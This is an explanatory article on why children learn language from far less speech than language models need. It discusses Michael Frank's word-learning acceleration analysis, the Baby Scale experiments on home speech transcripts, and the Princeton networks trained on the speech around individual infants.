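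Frank's newest proposed explanation is that children learn more from each additional stretch of language than from the one before, while language models don't. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Memory and processing speed improve during these years, and children can use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. This explanation overlaps with all three of his earlier ones, because a maturing brain is part of what evolution supplies, and older children can also learn more from what they see and from the people they talk to.

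### Easier tests for children

Part of the gap may still come from the unequal tests that Frank warned about. Psychologists give young children simple tasks with plenty of support, while AI researchers often give models complicated reasoning problems. Researchers had the same problem earlier with programs that model how infants split speech into words. The programs did poorly when judged against perfect adult accuracy, but most did fine on the tests that psychologists give to infants.

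Frank named two sets of tasks meant to compare models and children fairly, one on learning new words and one on infants' expectations about other people. Such comparisons are hard because most experiments with children use pictures, toys or people as well as language, so researchers can't run them on a text-only model.

Models also learn far more than a five-year-old does. A large model's training text covers programming, law, chemistry and dozens of languages, so some of those trillions of tokens go toward knowledge that no child has. Dividing the model's total by the child's therefore exaggerates how inefficiently the model learns language itself.

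Frank still expects a gap once the tests are fair. In 2023 he pointed out that adults could pass most of the tests then used for language models, and that even a 20-year-old who reads a lot had received less than a thousandth as much data as GPT-3.

### What a model can learn from 30 million words

In the 2023 article Frank wrote that models trained on human-like amounts of data could at best produce incoherent text resembling autocomplete, and showed no in-context learning. He made much the same point in August 2026, when *MIT Technology Review* interviewed him for "Kids outlearn AI—and we still don't know why". Wilkins (2026) reports in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* that Frank called recent progress in AI amazing but said toddlers can start producing sentences after about 10 to 30 million words. If you train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 30 million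 words, he said, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid".

That may be right about GPT-2's writing, but it is too harsh about what small models learn in general. In 2023 Frank had already mentioned TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories from which small models learned to write surprisingly well. But a large language model wrote the stories, so the small models benefited indirectly from its much larger training set.

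The evidence on grammar is stronger. Yang and colleagues' networks needed only 10 million words to generalize. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Bigger is not always better* that models can learn robust generalizations about language from human-sized data, though not yet in ways that are plausible for a child. These results are compatible with Frank's remark about nonsense, because choosing the better of two sentences is much easier than writing a paragraph. Hu and Frank had already found that small models do better when researchers measure their probabilities directly instead of asking them to produce an answer.

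In-context learning no longer seems to require vast amounts of human text, either. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's network learned to predict six languages in context without training on any human text, although it first needed 150 billion tokens of artificial data. Neither their experiment nor the grammar experiments involved learning a new game from a spoken explanation, which a child from the quiet home can do after hearing 6 million words.

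## What happens when models are trained on what children hear?

A toddler and a chatbot differ both in how they learn and in what they learn from, so comparing them directly can't show which difference matters. Researchers therefore hold one of the two fixed. BabyLM, a contest first held in 2023, fixes the training text at 10 million or 100 million tokens, some of it child-directed speech, and entrants try to build a network that learns more from it. Frank's group usually keeps the network the same and changes the text.

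In 2024 Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Frank found that networks seemed to learn less from child-directed speech alone than from BabyLM's mixture. This early result went against the idea that parents talk in a way that is especially easy to learn from. In *Baby Scale*, which looks more closely at what children hear, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) acknowledge that the earlier experiment gave no evidence about the reason for the difference.

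### One network, twenty homes

*Baby Scale* uses BabyView, a collection of recordings from cameras that children aged 6 to 36 months wore at home. The researchers took transcripts from 20 English-speaking families, with about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens per family and 2.8 million in total. They trained a separate network on each family's transcripts, several on mixtures of families, and one on all the transcripts. These are the scores for GPT-2 small, a network with 124 million parameters that started with no knowledge of language.

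| Test | Average for one family | All 20 families | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the grammatical sentence of two | 55% | 67% | 50% |
| Work out that a made-up kind of thing has the properties of its category | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| Pick the plausible continuation, using everyday knowledge of the world | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Match people's ratings of how similar two words are (correlation) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |

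The network trained on all the families had 20 times as much text as the average network trained on one family, and that probably explains most of its lead in grammar. When the researchers mixed families but kept the total at about 725,000 tokens, GPT-2 small scored 57% to 60%, compared with 58% when it was trained on the largest single family.

When models were trained on synthetic conversations between parents and children, written by GPT-4, all four scores rose steadily as the training text grew to 200 million tokens. Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home may not contain enough about the wider world, which children may learn about from books and outings. But a child in a talkative home hears 2.8 million words in under three months, so it is not surprising that a network trained on that many words learned nothing about the world.

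The researchers also computed 175 features of each dataset and looked for those that predicted a network's scores. The best predictors included how strongly neighboring words predicted each other, how varied the sequences of nouns, verbs and other word classes were, and how much the caregiver and the child each said. Developmental psychologists have likewise found that children benefit from hearing more speech and from hearing varied and complex speech. But with 175 features and only 25 datasets, some features will look important by chance. Several of the best predictors, such as how much the child said, also partly measure the dataset's size.

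In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained 144 networks on the speech around 16 children, giving each network 100,000 words to remove the effect of the amount of text. Differences in grammar test scores between networks trained on different children's data were then small compared with the variation from choosing a different sample of text or rerunning the training. So there is little evidence that the speech in some homes teaches grammar better than the speech in others, at least for this kind of network.

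Every child's networks predicted speech from that child's home better than speech from other homes. About 95% of this advantage came from words missing from the training text, which can include names and words for unusual household objects. A program that only counts sequences of up to five words showed much the same pattern, so the networks had mostly learned the vocabulary of each home.

The *Baby Scale* networks didn't help much in explaining which words children learn first, either. The researchers compared the probability a network gave to each CDI word with the age at which half of the BabyView children said it. The two were related, but the probabilities predicted that age no better than the word's frequency in speech did.

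### What video adds

Transcripts leave out what the child was looking at. SAYCam, an earlier set of head-camera recordings that Frank helped create, let researchers include that visual information. In 2024 a team at New York University trained a network on over 60 hours of video and audio from one child, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* reported that the network could link words to the right images more than half the time.

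EgoBabyVLM, a 2026 benchmark that Frank helped develop, sets a harder task. A model trains on about a thousand hours of head-camera video and then has to describe the world. Leading models did very badly. Parents often talk about things that are out of sight or happened earlier, and may point at an object without naming it, so adding video doesn't automatically make up for a shortage of words.

### Buckets and drops

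None of these experiments tests whether a learner gets better at learning over time. Frank addressed that question in his August 2026 paper on word learning.

Frank started from an established model of vocabulary growth. Each word is a bucket, and a drop falls in whenever the child hears the word. When the bucket is full, the child has learned the word. A child's vocabulary can suddenly grow faster even if every drop is the same size, because many buckets may fill at about the same time. So the well-known "vocabulary spurt" doesn't prove that children have started to learn more each time they hear a word. Frank wanted to know whether they do, which would mean that the drops get bigger.

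For child *i*, word *j* and age *t* in months, his formula is:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = ξᵢ + κᵢ ln(*t*/18) + ln(365) − δⱼ

*P* is the probability that the child says the word, so the left side is the log odds. ξ is the child's baseline efficiency at learning, δ is the word's difficulty, and 365 is the assumed number of waking hours in a month. κ (kappa) is the acceleration. If κ is 1, the odds that a child says a word grow in proportion to age, and so to how much language the child has heard. If κ is above 1, the odds grow faster than that, which Frank interprets as bigger drops.

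For example, suppose 10% of otherwise similar children say a word at 18 months, which makes the odds 1 to 9. At 24 months, these children are a third older and have heard about a third more language. If κ is 1, the odds rise by a third, and 13% of the children say the word. If κ is 11, the odds rise by a third eleven times in succession, to nearly 24 times their original value, and 72% say it.

Frank fitted the formula to CDI forms from 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. He included only children with at least three forms, because one form isn't enough to tell whether a child has always learned efficiently or is speeding up. The average κ in each of the five datasets was between 10.6 and 13.3. When he fixed κ at 1, the formula fitted far worse and implied that half of children wouldn't say some of these toddler words until age 21.

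In four sets of home recordings, the number of words a child heard per hour hardly changed with age, so parents talking more as their child grows is unlikely to explain the acceleration. Removing the easiest or hardest words from the analysis made little difference to κ.

Frank also predicted later forms from earlier ones for 371 Norwegian children. With five earlier forms, allowing for acceleration improved the prediction for 92% of the children. Giving each child a separate κ brought no further improvement, so the evidence is for acceleration in children generally. Researchers would need more frequent measurements to tell which children accelerate most.

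Faster processing of speech may explain part of the acceleration. In *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, Frank et al. (2026) combined data from many studies and found that word recognition keeps improving from infancy through age five and is closely tied to early vocabulary. A child who recognizes "the dog is chasing" more quickly has more time to work out what comes next.

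Known words can also help children learn new ones. For example, a child who knows "cup" may guess that an unfamiliar word refers to the other object on the table. But Frank cites a 2009 analysis by Chris Mitchell and Bob McMurray, which found that this help changes the timing of vocabulary growth but can't make it accelerate by itself. Learning to learn would therefore have to involve more than each new word making the next one easier to learn.

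### Measuring networks the same way

Parents can report which words their children say, but no such reports exist for language models, so Frank measured surprisal, the negative log of the probability a model gives to a word. Surprisal falls as the model learns when to expect that word. For about 600 CDI words, he measured how steeply surprisal fell as the amount of training text grew. This slope has the same units as κ.

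The networks were GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words from CHILDES, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. Frank followed individual networks through training, but they went over the same text up to 20 times, which a child can't do. So he also trained 180 networks on different amounts of text, from half a million words to 24 million, and compared the finished networks. κ was close to 1 in both analyses.

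He then looked at how much the networks gained from additional data overall. A scaling law is a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as its training data or size grows. This one fitted the networks almost perfectly:

*L* = *E* + *B*/*D*^0.32

*L* is the average surprisal, *D* is the number of words in the training text, and *B* is a constant. *E* is the error that would remain no matter how much data the network had, because nobody can fully predict what people will say. Each doubling of the data cuts the error above *E* by about 20%, since 2^−0.32 is about 0.80, so two doublings leave about 64% of it.

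On a comparable measure, the children's proportional gains rose as they got older. Some of this contrast with the models comes from the formulas. A scaling law of this form always gives a constant percentage gain, while the S-shaped curve Frank used for children can raise the gain as a child nears the end of the checklist. But he calculates that the curve alone could raise the gain only to 1, while with acceleration the gain rises toward the child's own κ.

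### Bigger drops or a full bucket?

One weakness of the comparison is that parents report only whether a child says a word, while a model's surprisal falls gradually. Such a yes-or-no measure can make steady learning look sudden.

Suppose that children hear a word twice a month on average, at random times, and start saying it once they have heard it 44 times, with every hearing counting the same. About 11% of them will say the word by 18 months and about 74% by 24 months, which is almost what Frank's formula gives when κ is 11. So a high κ could mean that each hearing counts for more as children get older, or only that a word takes many equal hearings and children say it soon after they have heard it enough times.

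Frank's formula with κ fixed at 1 describes much more gradual learning. If 10% of children said a word at 18 months, it would take until they were over 13 for half of all children to say it. Rejecting that version doesn't rule out other kinds of learning at a constant rate.

Frank fit the same S-shaped curve to the children and the networks, and κ was still far higher for the children. Using the same curve removes the difference in formulas, but the children's data are still yes-or-no answers, while the networks' data are surprisal values. Researchers could compare them more fairly by counting a word as learned once a network's surprisal for it falls below a cutoff, then measuring what share of networks have learned it at each amount of data.

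Children hear later-learned words fewer times before saying them, which is better evidence for acceleration. Frank estimated these exposures from how often each word occurs in CHILDES. The age at which children learned a word accounted for 38% of the variation in exposures among nouns, but 13% or less among verbs, descriptive words and function words such as "the". A toddler checklist probably also favors rare words that are easy for some other reason, since listing a rare word that few toddlers learn would be of little use.

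Children also get better at saying words during the same months, so they may start saying many words that they already understood. Frank acknowledges this problem, and also that his evidence is a statistical fit rather than an experiment that changed what children heard. He wants to repeat the analysis with direct tests of vocabulary.

His paper's title is also too broad in referring to "language models" in general. He trained only GPT-2 models, all from scratch. As Frank notes, models trained on far more text can learn from examples in a prompt, and other training methods may produce rapid word learning.

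### A network that kept pace with eight children

A Princeton group led by Uri Hasson seems at first to have found the opposite. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes recordings from 15 American homes with 17 infants, made for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained eight separate networks, each on the speech around one of these children. *Science* published the research in November 2026, as Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reported in the Russian magazine *N + 1*.

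These networks learned from sound and began with no knowledge of words or speech sounds. One part of the network learned to divide speech into short units, and another learned to predict the next unit. The researchers made the task easier by replacing the noisy recordings with clean computer-generated speech based on the transcripts. They counted a word as learned once the network had confidently predicted it 15 times in speech outside its training data.

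With enough data, the networks learned thousands of words. They also learned the CDI words at close to the children's pace. On average, a network reached each vocabulary milestone within 22 days of the child.

But Raviv and colleagues had fitted three settings to each child's own vocabulary curve:

- They set how often the network updated itself using the age at which the child understood 50 words.
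- They timed a rise in its learning rate to the age at which the child understood about half of the checklist.
- They chose the amount of repetition that made the network's curve match the child's best.

The close match in timing is therefore not an independent prediction. Parents' reports of which words their children understood also ended at 16 months, so the researchers had to extrapolate the later part of each child's curve. The networks matched the steepness of the curves less well, generally starting late and then learning faster than the children.

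At the end of each simulated day, the network went over speech from earlier days, so it processed 25 to 40 times as much speech as it had received that day. With five passes or fewer, it struggled to learn words. The researchers compare this repetition to the brain's replay of memories during sleep, but it also gave the network far more practice than the number of recorded words suggests.

The two results are compatible. Frank's networks had no built-in change that made them learn faster later on. Raviv and colleagues raised the learning rate during training and increased the daily speech from two hours to eight as the simulated child grew, which added a rough version of the maturation that Frank thinks ordinary language models lack. They also scored words yes or no, which can produce a steep curve without any acceleration, and they compared the networks with what children understood, while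 Frank studied what children said. Training the same networks with a constant learning rate and daily amount of speech, and then estimating κ, would help show which of these choices mattered.

The Princeton networks also needed a great deal of speech to keep pace with children. One child, whom the researchers call Coral, heard about 10 million words a year. When they gave Coral's network a tenth of the daily speech, or roughly 83,000 words a month, it had learned none of the 649 checklist words by 24 months. With 30%, it learned 80. Children in very quiet homes hear less speech than that and still learn to talk. A network with settings chosen for less speech might do better.
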